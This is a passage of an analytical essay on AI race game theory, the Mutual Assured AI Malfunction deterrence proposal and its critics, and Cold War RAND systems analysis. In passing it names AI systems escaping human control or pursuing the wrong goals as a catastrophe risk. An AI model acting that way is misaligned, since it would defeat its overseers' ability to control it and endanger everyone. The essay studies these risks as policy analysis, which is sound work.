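Abraham and colleagues, who work at RAND, imagine two countries, such as the United States and China. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that builds AGI first gets a payoff *A*, and the other gets *B* from adopting the technology later. At equal speeds, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for the harm from misuse, loss of control over the AI or conflict between great powers.

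Let first place be worth 100 and second place 20, and let *x* be 25 percent. If both countries keep to the baseline, each can expect 60, halfway between the two prizes. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first by 25 percentage points. Since first place is worth 80 more than second, the extra speed is worth 20 to it, before subtracting the cost of haste. The expected payoffs for one country are:

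| What the countries do | If haste costs 10 | If haste costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| It accelerates, its rival does not | 70 | 50 |
| Neither accelerates | 60 | 60 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| Its rival accelerates, it does not | 30 | 10 |

When haste costs 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, and the race is a prisoner's dilemma. When haste costs 30, a country whose rival keeps to the baseline does better by doing the same, and the race becomes a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. In general the race is a prisoner's dilemma if

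(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

Even in the stag hunt, each country has to guess what the other will do, so Ellsberg's critical risk applies here too. If the penalty for haste is 30, restraint is the better choice for a country only if it thinks the chance of its rival accelerating is below a third. If the penalty is 100, that threshold rises to 80 percent, so an agreement can survive more suspicion when the disaster would be worse.

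Governments can also change course, so Abraham and colleagues model the game in rounds. Each round has a fixed chance that AGI arrives and ends the game, and until then both countries benefit from ordinary AI progress. The countries can agree to keep to the baseline, on the understanding that if either accelerates, both will accelerate from then on.

Such a threat can sustain an agreement even when a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose haste carries a penalty of 10, and a round without AGI earns each country 5 if both are careful and 3 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 8. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, keeping the agreement is worth 105 and breaking it 83.5. If the chance is 50 percent, keeping it is worth 65 and breaking it 65.5, so the agreement collapses, because there is less chance of a later round in which to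 punish the country that broke it. The threat also works only if each country notices when the other has sped up. Abraham and colleagues keep the chance of AGI constant, but they acknowledge that it may rise as knowledge accumulates. In that case an agreement would be hardest to sustain shortly before AGI arrived.

These results depend on several assumptions:

- Exactly one country is certain to build AGI, so the two cannot agree to do without it.
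- Each government controls the pace of its companies.
- Both countries face the same payoffs and risks, and both know what these are.
- Accelerating makes a country more likely to win, and first place is better than second.
- The cost of haste is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, and both pay it even if the careful country wins.

Abraham and colleagues discuss relaxing most of these assumptions. For instance, a cautious country might benefit from copying the leader, or a minor accident might cause a public backlash that slows the country that is rushing.

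### When both sides can stop

The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* drops the first assumption, that somebody will certainly build AGI, and compares building superintelligence with leaving it unbuilt. If both countries pause, both score 0. If one builds and keeps its system under control, it wins *W* and its rival loses the same amount. With probability *p* the system instead causes a catastrophe, and both countries suffer a loss *D* of size |*D*|. If both build, each has an even chance of being first, and only the first system matters because it can defeat or prevent any later one.

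If winning is worth 100, catastrophe is worth −900, and the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent, a country that builds while its rival pauses can expect 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 900, or 50. It would get 0 by pausing too, so it is tempted to build. If its rival builds, it can expect −45 by building and −140 by pausing. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because each country does better by building whatever its rival does, yet both would do better if both paused.

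At a 20 percent risk, building alone is worth −100. Neither country now wants to build if the other will pause. But if the other is going to build, joining the race is worth −180 and staying out −260, so each would still race if it expected the other to. The dilemma has become a stag hunt. The change happens where building alone is worth exactly nothing, at

*p* = *W* ÷ (*W* + |*D*|).

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, a mutual pause becomes acceptable at a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the chance at 10 percent or more, so by this reckoning leaders with their views should be able to accept a pause. The post's claim covers only incentives, not the politics of reaching an agreement.

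The formula for the line between a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma does not include the harm from losing, which people who favor racing usually stress. The line depends on whether a country would build while its rival paused, and in that case the country cannot lose the race. The harm from losing does affect how much a country must trust its rival before pausing. In the example with a 20 percent risk, a country should pause if it puts the chance of its rival building below about 56 percent. If the harm from losing were 500 instead of 100, that threshold would drop to about 29 percent. The game would still be a stag hunt, but a moderately suspicious government would race.

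### When the rival will not stop

David Tan, who works on finance, comes close to the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026). In his model, two countries are close to deploying AGI, and each can deploy first or let its rival do so. Suppose again that the prize is 100, that the probability of catastrophe is 20 percent, and that each country loses 900 if it happens. Suppose also that deploying subtracts 10 from a country's payoff and that the winner gets the whole prize.

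Deploying first is then worth 80 − 180 − 10, or −110. Letting the rival deploy first is worth −180, because the follower gets no prize and suffers the same catastrophe. The country therefore deploys, although it expects to be worse off than if AGI had never existed. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the two figures would be −290 and −360, but the gap would still be 70, so the country would make the same choice.

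Tan calls the range in which this happens the "suicide region". In this example, a country would deploy at an expected loss whenever the prize was worth between 12.5 and 237.5. Doubling the damage from the catastrophe raises the upper limit to 462.5 and leaves the lower limit unchanged. A worse catastrophe therefore does not discourage anyone from deploying, and it widens the range of prize values for which deployment is a mistake.

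With the same values for the prize, catastrophe and risk, the forum post's formula makes the race a stag hunt. The results differ because the two models rest on different assumptions about the rival. Tan compares deploying first with deploying second and leaves out the case in which both countries wait, which would be worth 0 to each. He acknowledges this, writing that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas in his model the rival's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred."

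RAND's model gives the same result under the same assumption, that the rival is certain to accelerate. A country then suffers the harm from haste whatever it does, so no amount of harm would make restraint worthwhile. In the table, accelerating in that case beats restraint by 20 points in both columns, 50 against 30 and 30 against 10. The size of the harm matters only to the extent that the rival might hold back. If the harm were 2,000 points, restraint would be worthwhile even for a country that was 98 percent sure its rival would accelerate.

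In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible. They also argue that a country can influence what its rival does, and that racing makes the rival more likely to race. Tan's model fits the last weeks before deployment better than the preceding years, when governments can still change each other's expectations.

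Tan contrasts the AI race with the nuclear standoff, in which waiting meant survival and a more destructive war made a first strike less attractive. He reasons that a nuclear power could retaliate, while the loser of an AGI race might be unable to. This is a good reason to fear coming second, but it doesn't explain why a rival facing the same catastrophe would be certain to deploy. Waiting was safe in the nuclear case only if the other side waited too, and Wohlstetter and Ellsberg worried that it might not.

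The race gets worse in Tan's model if each country trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Suppose a country thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent. Following is then worth −270, and the advantage of deploying first grows from 70 to 160. If the catastrophe is twice as bad, the advantage grows to 250. The people most worried about disaster therefore have the strongest reason to hurry if they think their own side is the more careful one, and both sides can think this at once.

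Tan doubts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would slow the race, since countries would learn from it only that disasters are worse than they had thought. But each government could also conclude from an accident that the other was frightened enough to stop. His model leaves out that effect because the rival in it always deploys.

Tan would rather change the payoffs. He proposes, for instance, that the winner share the prize. In the example, the winner would have to give up about 49 percent of it to keep either country from deploying earlier than is best for the two together. A promise to share would be as hard to believe as the American promises of restraint that Patell and Guest studied. Tan also suggests that developers post a bond and forfeit it if they deploy without a safety certificate. To work fully, the bond would have to be twice one country's loss from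 the catastrophe, and Tan admits that nobody could pay that.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, changes what the countries can do to each other. The United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but the first game in the series ends with each sabotaging the other. Root then adds the "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, repeated play and the possibility of a preemptive strike, each of which makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation against the spread of AGI becomes possible when he includes risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse or AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

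Root agrees with Abraham and colleagues that shared danger can make cooperation worthwhile, but the two RAND publications differ on the effect of repetition. Playing many rounds could save an agreement between the countries in Abraham and colleagues' model, which choose how fast to go, but it makes matters worse between Root's countries, which can sabotage each other. "Repeated games encourage cooperation" would therefore be poor advice to a government that did not know which situation it was in.

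### An older quarrel about numbers

Critics made similar complaints about nuclear strategy in the 1960s. The political theorist Philip Green objected in *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence* that game theory requires a numerical value for every outcome. Its founders, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, had shown that such values could be assigned in theory, but Green saw no reason to believe that anyone could assign them in practice to goods such as national survival. He noted that others had already pointed this out, including Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician who had written about games and conflict.

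Green also thought that calculation gave opinions undeserved authority. Conclusions worked out from premises seem more solid, but "assumptions are personal opinions too" until somebody gives a reason to accept them. His main example was Herman Kahn, who at different points put the deaths from a "likely" nuclear attack anywhere between 2 million and 90 million. Green could find no principle behind the choice of figure, and wrote that with data like that "one can prove anything".

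Green was a little kinder to Schelling, who at least ran experiments. In one of them, two people had to divide $100 between themselves without talking to each other, and they kept the money only if their divisions matched. Players often succeeded, which Schelling took as support for his ideas about focal points in war. Green replied that the players came from the same culture, had little or nothing at stake and did not hate each other. When the psychologist Morton Deutsch induced something like real hostility in similar experiments, his tentative conclusions were the opposite of Schelling's. Green asked why anyone should believe one set of experiments and not the other.

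Green's most serious charge was that strategists considered options and chose examples that always seemed to favor the deterrence policies they already supported. In his view, Kahn never seriously examined disarmament, and the models were ways of "logically describing—but not of validating" a policy chosen in advance.

Hedley Bull (1968), in *Strategic Studies and Its Critics*, defended the strategists against critics who had questioned their methods, their usefulness to society and even their integrity. Bull, a leading scholar of international relations, thought some of the attacks too scurrilous to deserve a reply, but he accepted that others raised "issues of real importance". Two years earlier, in *International Theory* (1966), he had argued for a "classical approach" to international relations that relied on history, philosophy and judgment, so one could evidently value strategic studies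 without believing that it was a science.

*The Science of Strategy*, a later account of RAND's theorists, also defends them against the complaint that they ignored culture and much else that shapes decisions. The weapons were so new that these omissions may have been reasonable. That newness is a better excuse for a first attempt at a model than for confidence in its results.

Green was right that nobody could measure the payoffs, and nobody can measure them for AI either. In the forum post, the risk of catastrophe that divides the two games is 50 percent if catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is ninety-nine times as bad. Two people who agree that the risk is 5 percent can therefore disagree about which game they are in, and no experiment will settle the matter, because the ratio depends partly on values. One reader of the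 post pointed out that a leader who hoped superintelligence would cure aging might care enormously about building it quickly, though the citizens who would share the risk might not.

But some conclusions do not need measured payoffs, because the type of game depends only on how each side ranks the outcomes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who use the payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0 to set out the case for racing, warn readers to ignore everything but the order of the numbers. A side's ranking is also much easier to find out than the size of its payoffs. One could ask officials who want to race whether they would still build AGI if they knew for certain that China had stopped. Those who say no are in a stag hunt and should be spending money on ways to verify what China is doing. Those who say yes have a reason to build AGI that does not depend on China, and they ought to defend it openly.

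Ellsberg described his own model as a machine for asking questions, which fits this use well. Green's objection is stronger against models that people treat as impartial. Abraham and colleagues call their model "mathematically neutral". Its algebra is neutral, but the decision to treat AGI as certain is not, because it removes the option of leaving AGI unbuilt, much as Kahn passed over disarmament. Someone who looked only at the payoff table would not notice the omission.

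An assumption of this kind can matter more than any of the numbers. In RAND's model, the forum post's and Tan's, a country that is certain its rival will race does better to race as well, however terrible the disaster, as long as the prize is worth more than the cost of deployment. Although the three models agree, the result in RAND's depends on the assumption that both countries bear the cost of haste even if the careful one wins. If a careful winner would instead prevent the disaster, then with the payoffs used earlier, a careful country facing a fast rival would still have a 25 percent chance of getting there first and making AGI safe. Once the cost of haste exceeded 80, a country would do better to keep to the baseline, even if it was certain that its rival would not.

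## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a deterrence proposal for superintelligence

In most models of an AI race, countries can only choose how fast to go. Root's countries could also sabotage each other, which made their rivalry worse. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed Scale AI at the time, which supplies data for training AI systems. Their proposal is the fullest attempt so far to apply nuclear doctrine to AI. They named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a surprise attack.

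The idea of attacking AI projects predates MAIM. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international moratorium on frontier AI, whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Yudkowsky wanted an agreement first, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to threaten sabotage without one because those states will fear for their survival.

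### From a rival's lead to sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use the term "intelligence recursion" for AI systems designing their own successors with hardly any human help. If one state's systems could do this, a lead of a few months might grow until no rival could close it. A state with the only superintelligence might build weapons that defeated its rivals' nuclear forces. It might also lose control of its systems, which would endanger everyone. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whether they expect it to succeed or fail.

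Promises would not reassure rival states. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) doubt that an American assurance of peaceful use would comfort Russia. Patell and Guest met the same problem when they looked for ways to make American restraint believable.

Hendrycks and Khoja also think that rivals have the means to act. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. A rival could start with covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks and physical attacks, and finally threaten things unrelated to AI. Strategists call such a sequence an escalation ladder. Each step is more serious than the last, and the other side can back down at any point.

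A state that expects rivals to sabotage its AI project has less reason to seek dominance, since the project would probably fail before it gave the state an advantage. The United States and China can each sabotage the other's projects, so in theory both hold back.

This situation could produce panicky attacks, and much of the proposal is about preventing them. Governments would tell each other which AI projects they would find intolerable. They would build data centers away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and let inspectors or AI tools check how they were being used. They would also avoid heavily fortifying the data centers, because a rival could see that as preparation for a bid for dominance.

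MAIM is one of three parts of the strategy. The second is nonproliferation, which means keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other uncontrolled users. The third is competitiveness, which means making sure other countries do not reach superintelligence first.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025) lists seven features that make nuclear retaliation almost certain and finds that MAIM lacks several of them and may lack the rest. Two of the seven are that nuclear weapons stay under their owners' control and that everyone understands how the standoff works. The table compares the other five.

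| What deterrence needs | Nuclear weapons | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| A known red line | A nuclear attack | Fully automated AI research, which may arrive by degrees |
| A visible trigger | Defenders can see missiles coming | Rivals have to judge progress in software from outside |
| Attribution | The victim knows who attacked | A missile strike is easy to trace, covert sabotage is not |
| A threat that works when carried out | A retaliatory strike is very likely to succeed | Sabotage may only delay a project |
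| Means of retaliation that survive | Some weapons outlast a first strike | A state may be unable to act once its rival has superintelligence |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishing an attack after it happens, while MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it is finished. Strategists call the first deterrence by punishment and the second deterrence by denial. They argue that a saboteur does not need weapons that can survive a first strike, because it is not waiting to be attacked. They also argue that it can remain anonymous, because a state loses its project whether or not it knows who sabotaged it.

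Their point about second strikes is correct, but it exposes a weakness in MAIM. Tan includes a nuclear standoff in his model for comparison. Suppose a state loses 10 by striking first, and another 900 if it fails to disarm its enemy. With an even chance of disarming the enemy, it would strike only for a prize worth more than 920. If most of the enemy's weapons are protected and the chance is 10 percent, the prize would have to exceed 8,200. A state with protected weapons can also wait, because it can still respond after being attacked. A state relying on MAIM has to act while its rival is still vulnerable, so uncertainty about the rival's progress gives it a reason to act sooner.

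The claim about attribution is weaker. Hendrycks and Khoja want early, limited sabotage to communicate "rising discomfort" and show a willingness to go further. But a data center's owner can't learn from an unexplained failure who is uncomfortable or what would satisfy them. Even North Vietnam, which always knew who was bombing it, received no precise demands.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest American action against Iran's nuclear program as a closer parallel than MAD. It is closer because the aim there was also to stop a weapon from being built. But unlike Iran, the United States and China both have nuclear weapons they could use to retaliate.

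### Whether sabotage would deter anyone

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published the same month as the proposal, pointed out that a state loses its program whether it gives it up to avoid sabotage or carries on and is sabotaged. Since the threatened loss is no larger than the loss from giving in, the state might as well carry on.

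Ellsberg's critical risk depends heavily on how much a government would lose if its program were stopped. Suppose the government values superintelligence at 100 and giving up at 0. If being stopped would leave it no worse off than giving up, that outcome is also worth 0, and the government will continue unless it is certain to fail. If it would also lose 25 in wasted investment, its critical risk is 100 ÷ 125, so saboteurs would have to succeed at least 80 percent of the time. If the saboteurs threatened wider damage that brought the loss to 400, the critical risk would fall to 20 percent.

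Abecassis doubts that sabotage can be anywhere near reliable enough for the smaller threat to work. Developers can restore an earlier version of damaged work. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the exercises Abecassis had seen, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped either. These games are a small and artificial sample, but if they are any guide, a state would have to threaten things other than AI to get its way, which Abecassis considers much more likely to lead to uncontrolled escalation.

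Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to continue its bid for dominance. That state would have to spend money on protection instead of research. It might choose less alarming methods, and if it refused all talks and fortified itself, everyone would know what it intended. These effects could make sabotage useful for slowing a race, but the original claim was that fear of sabotage would keep states from making such a bid at all.

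The saboteur also risks retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar American warnings to show that a vague threat can deter, and they observe that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. But if those warnings have protected the grid, they may also protect American data centers, which would make China's threat to sabotage them less believable.

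The same problem is more severe for physical attacks. Mazarr writes in the early 2026 essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. An attacker might not need to hit them all, since the most advanced work is concentrated in fewer places. But a smaller number of targets is also easier to defend or duplicate.

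### Knowing when to attack

Hendrycks and his co-authors' main example of a red line is a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. Abecassis thinks this red line is far too late. Some people expect the step from automated research to a decisive advantage to take days or weeks, which would give a rival hardly any time to notice. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections suggest the step would take months to years.

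If AI systems take over research gradually, a rival could not identify a single day when the line was crossed. Critics call this salami slicing. Abecassis adds that ordinary work on a better programming system also improves the system's ability to do AI research, so a state could approach the line without intending to.

Hendrycks and Khoja don't think a deterrent needs an exact line. Governments can start with a vague one and clarify it in talks, and if the talks fail, the first acts of sabotage will show that someone has crossed it. A vague threat can restrain a cautious government, but it works less well on one that is making gradual progress and believes it hasn't crossed the line.

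Even if states agree on a line, someone has to detect when it is crossed. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that the easiest things to watch, such as chips and data centers, may be poor indicators of progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that cost much less than comparable American ones. Its developers partly credited better algorithms, which are hard to see from outside.

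Arnold worries about both missed signs and false alarms. A country buying chips for a national cloud service might appear to be racing to superintelligence. Suppose one suspicious project in twenty is a real bid for dominance, and an intelligence agency recognizes nine in ten real bids but also raises the alarm over one in ten harmless projects. Out of a thousand suspicious projects, the agency would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so the chance that an alarm pointed to a real bid would be only 32 percent.

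Whether a government attacks on such evidence depends on how much it expects to lose if the threat is real. If an attack would do it 40 units of harm and prevent a loss of 100, it should attack only when the chance of a real threat is above 40 percent, so it would hold off. If it expects to lose 400 under a dominant rival, the threshold drops to 10 percent and it would attack. The people most convinced by the argument for MAIM would therefore attack on the weakest evidence.

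Rehman and colleagues expected the outcome to be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other almost to the point of paranoia. Mazarr repeats the warning and adds that a side that reached superintelligence before being attacked could prevent the attack. That gives the attacker another reason to strike early, which turns a deterrent into a plan for preventive war.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information and sudden breakthroughs make war more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence, which would produce these dangers with or without MAIM. They argue that talks, inspections and an agreed ladder of responses should reduce the dangers. This is a fair defense of the talks and inspections, but the threat itself is harder to defend this way, because Hendrycks and Khoja also expect international norms to become "more accepting" of efforts to disrupt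 AI projects. Today's norms are one reason a government would hesitate to act on a doubtful alarm.

Inspections would help, but Abecassis finds the plan for getting them circular. States would use the threat of sabotage to make their rivals accept inspections, but they would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Spying could provide that information without inspections as long as security at AI companies remains poor. But Arnold points out that spies who can follow a rival's progress can also steal its methods, which would speed up their own side's work.

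Some critics draw different conclusions from the lack of information. Abecassis would move the red line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, which outsiders can see. This would prevent the development of advanced AI, not just a bid for dominance, so some of its benefits would be lost. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a set of essays commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, contains conflicting views. Sarah Kreps thinks that a long period of uncertainty is the main danger, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is already leading companies to neglect safety. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognizable,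 for instance by running it on distinct hardware, because inspectors cannot otherwise tell it from civilian AI without exposing a country's secrets.

### Delaney's three premises

In December 2025 Oscar Delaney returned to the subject with a more careful version of the argument. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, takes the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, though he notes that the roles could be reversed and that Russia may have more reason for sabotage than China. He separates a prediction, that sabotage or the threat of it will stop the United States from building superintelligence alone, from a recommendation that people should try to bring this about. The prediction needs three premises, and he gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

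- **China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence (70 percent).** Chinese intelligence will probably follow American progress closely. But many influential people in China doubt that today's methods lead to superintelligence, and even a superintelligence might struggle to disable every Chinese nuclear weapon.
- **China responds with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (60 percent).** Sovereignty matters enough to China to justify large risks. On the other hand, it may fear escalation, or expect to catch up by copying or stealing American models.
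- **The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).** American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance. Yet leaders may think China is bluffing, or refuse to look weak.

The product of these probabilities is about 25 percent. The same estimates imply a 42 percent chance that China carries out damaging sabotage, and a 17 percent chance that it does so and the United States refuses to back down. Refusing could mean anything from moving the work to better-protected sites to fighting a war. The 17 percent figure should worry anyone who wants to encourage MAIM as a route to stability.

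Delaney's second premise requires China to delay American AI by attacking it. If the threat worked perfectly, the United States would hold back and China would have nothing to attack, so his 25 percent estimate excludes the outcome in which MAIM works best. He is estimating something closer to compellence than to deterrence. He recognizes that the United States might decide not to race because it foresaw such attacks, but he gives no separate probability for that.

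Delaney thinks people can reasonably disagree about the recommendation. Someone who believes that making superintelligence safe will take many extra years may accept some risk of war to get them. Someone who thinks it will be fairly easy, or who fears nuclear war more, may prefer to let the United States go ahead. Better ways to verify an agreement and more research on AI safety would help in either case.

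### Protection instead of sabotage

In his contribution to the RAND and Perry World House essays, Karl Mueller describes three types of strategy for averting attacks on AGI projects. A state can protect its projects so that attacks are likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals so that they see less need to attack. MAIM conflicts with the first because it depends on each side's projects remaining vulnerable.

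Mazarr proposes combining protection with reassurance in what he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch foreign AI closely and keep investing so that it did not fall far behind. Above all, it would disperse and defend its data centers, strengthen cybersecurity and make sure that essential services could run during a disruption. Mazarr expects the plan to depend mostly on these preparations, because promises alone will not settle much between governments that distrust each other.

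RAND's AGI Rideout strategy is a related proposal. To ride out a nuclear attack is to absorb it before deciding how to respond. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to be able to do something similar in the transition to AGI. They propose making the country's AI companies, data centers and other infrastructure more resilient, and developing ways to counter the weapons that a rival's AI might produce. A rival would then gain less from attacking American AI or from using its own lead for aggression. The strategy's priority is to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave future leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

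In another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) gives a more competitive reason for resilience. Jackson measures success by a country's gains from AI minus its losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. By that measure, a country that handles setbacks well could come out ahead in the long run even if a rival built the most advanced systems.

Advocates of both approaches appeal to the Cold War. Mazarr says that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of MAD, which rested on neither side being able to disarm the other. That is true of the weapons, since submarines protected the missiles, but the 1972 agreement on missile defenses helped keep cities exposed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang in effect treat data centers like cities, which each side leaves open to attack so that neither will try for dominance. Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller treat them more like missiles,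 which cause less anxiety when a surprise attack cannot destroy them. The precedent supports both approaches, because a data center may serve the civilian economy and also be where a state develops the weapons its rival fears.

The disagreement is mostly about how quickly a lead can grow. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, at different times in different fields, and many of its benefits to take years to appear. Governments would then have time to respond, and protection would make them calmer. In a fast recursion, the same protection could let one state complete a bid for dominance while the others watched. Wildeford and Delaney mention a similar strategy in which the United States would fortify its projects, keep them secret, and threaten massive retaliation for any sabotage. They call it risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

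Nuclear weapons might limit the danger even then. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the same collection as Mueller, argues that AGI is unlikely to give anyone a reliable disarming strike or a perfect defense. The attacker could never test such an operation realistically, and the defender could use decoys, isolate its control systems from outside networks, or find other ways to deliver its warheads. If Fearon is right, a state that falls behind in AI still can't be safely invaded, so it has much less reason to risk war over a data center. Mueller replies that leaders act on what they believe, so they might attack out of fear of a disarming strike even if one was technically impossible.

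### What governments have done

Hendrycks and Schmidt wrote in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that they expected MAIM to become "the default regime" as nations recognized the danger. The Center for AI Safety published a statement that policymakers "must put this strategy into action". By late 2026, no government appears to have announced MAIM as its policy or adopted the RAND alternatives.

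Mazarr found in early 2026 that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to be thinking in these terms. American officials assumed that they were ahead and could stay there. Most reports on Chinese officials suggested that they saw a gradual competition in which using AI mattered as much as having the best model. Chinese concern has since become more public. Gunitsky (2026) reports in *We're all going to die?* that China's state security minister wrote in September that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. The warning shows that Beijing is worried about American AI, as MAIM requires, but it falls well short of threatening sabotage.

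Intelligence services may be preparing sabotage in secret, as Hendrycks and Khoja assume. That would give a government the option of attacking, but to deter a rival, it would also have to let that rival know that the threat existed and roughly what would trigger an attack.

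## Systems analysis, from bomber bases to the security of AI models

RAND has proposed ways to protect American data centers from sabotage. In the 1950s it studied a similar problem, how to protect American bombers. It used systems analysis, which compares whole alternatives by cost and effect under explicit assumptions, though the method's first big test had gone badly.

### Paxson's cheap bombers

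RAND mathematician Edwin Paxson used "systems analysis" to mean the study of a military operation together with all the activities around it, according to Invention & Technology's *How Rand Invented The Postwar World*. He led RAND's first large study of this kind, on how to bomb the Soviet Union, and finished it soon after the Soviets' first atomic test in 1949. Hounshell (1997), in *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*, calls the study a "debacle". Paxson's team compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs to find the one that would do the most damage per dollar in a single strike. The best by this measure was a huge fleet of cheap bombers much like those of the Second World War.

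Air Force officers, nearly all of them pilots, hated the study. They had hoped that RAND would recommend an aircraft far better than anything then flying. Their reaction was partly professional pride, but the study was also flawed, because Paxson had ignored how little fissile material the United States had for making bombs.

Which bomber is better can depend on whether damage is measured per dollar or per bomb. In an invented example, $1 billion buys either 500 old-style bombers or 100 jets, and each aircraft carries one bomb. Forty percent of the old bombers reach their targets, and 80 percent of the jets do. If bombs are plentiful, the old bombers destroy 200 targets and the jets only 80. If the country has just 100 bombs, the old bombers destroy 40 targets and the jets still destroy 80, because fewer bombs are lost with their aircraft.

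Before analysts can calculate the best option, someone has to decide what "best" means. Analysts at RAND called this the specification problem. A second large study, on air defense, also disappointed them. After 1951 RAND gave up looking for a general theory of air warfare and turned to narrower questions.

### Choosing what to measure

A systems analyst states an objective, lists different ways of meeting it, and estimates what each would cost and achieve. The analyst then changes the assumptions, especially those about the enemy, to see which options still do well. The analyst recommends an option that does well under most of the assumptions, even if another would do slightly better in the expected case.

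RAND taught the method to Air Force audiences in a one-week course. In his lecture *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design*, Wohlstetter (1958) warned that the calculations were the easiest part to teach and not the most important. An analyst also had to ask a useful question and invent options that nobody had proposed. He said the method was "not a substitute for sense", but it forced people to state their assumptions so others could attack them.

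Wohlstetter's example of a bad measure was the number of bombers that would survive an enemy attack. By that standard, the best possible force would be unassembled bombers buried under concrete in the Antarctic, which would be safe from attack but no threat to the Soviet Union. He preferred to measure the cost of destroying a given set of targets while the enemy defended them and attacked the bombers' bases.

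### The bomber bases

Wohlstetter had used that measure in the study that made his name. In the summer of 1951 the Air Staff, the Air Force's headquarters, asked RAND about the bombers of the Strategic Air Command (SAC). The full results appeared in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954). The team considered building costs, weather and terrain, noting for instance that an Arctic base might cost five times as much to build as one elsewhere. But they concentrated on four distances: from a base to its targets, the best places to enter Soviet air defenses, its supplies, and the enemy's bombers.

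The Strategic Air Command's main bomber, the B-47, could reach a target about 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refueling. Targets in the Soviet industrial heartland were 3,300 to more than 6,000 nautical miles from bases in the United States. The Air Force had therefore planned to send most of its B-47s overseas when a war began, which would put them closer to Soviet bombers as well as to their targets.

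The team compared four systems, using the same aircraft and the same home bases in each.

| Where the bombers operate in wartime | Result |
|---|---|
| Overseas bases near the Soviet Union | Moderate cost if the Soviets attack with few bombs, very high if they use many |
| Overseas bases farther back | The worst of the four: expensive to operate and still vulnerable |
| US bases, with refueling in the air | Few losses on the ground, but a very high cost for tanker aircraft |
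| US bases, with refueling on the ground overseas | The lowest cost, which hardly rises with the size of the attack |

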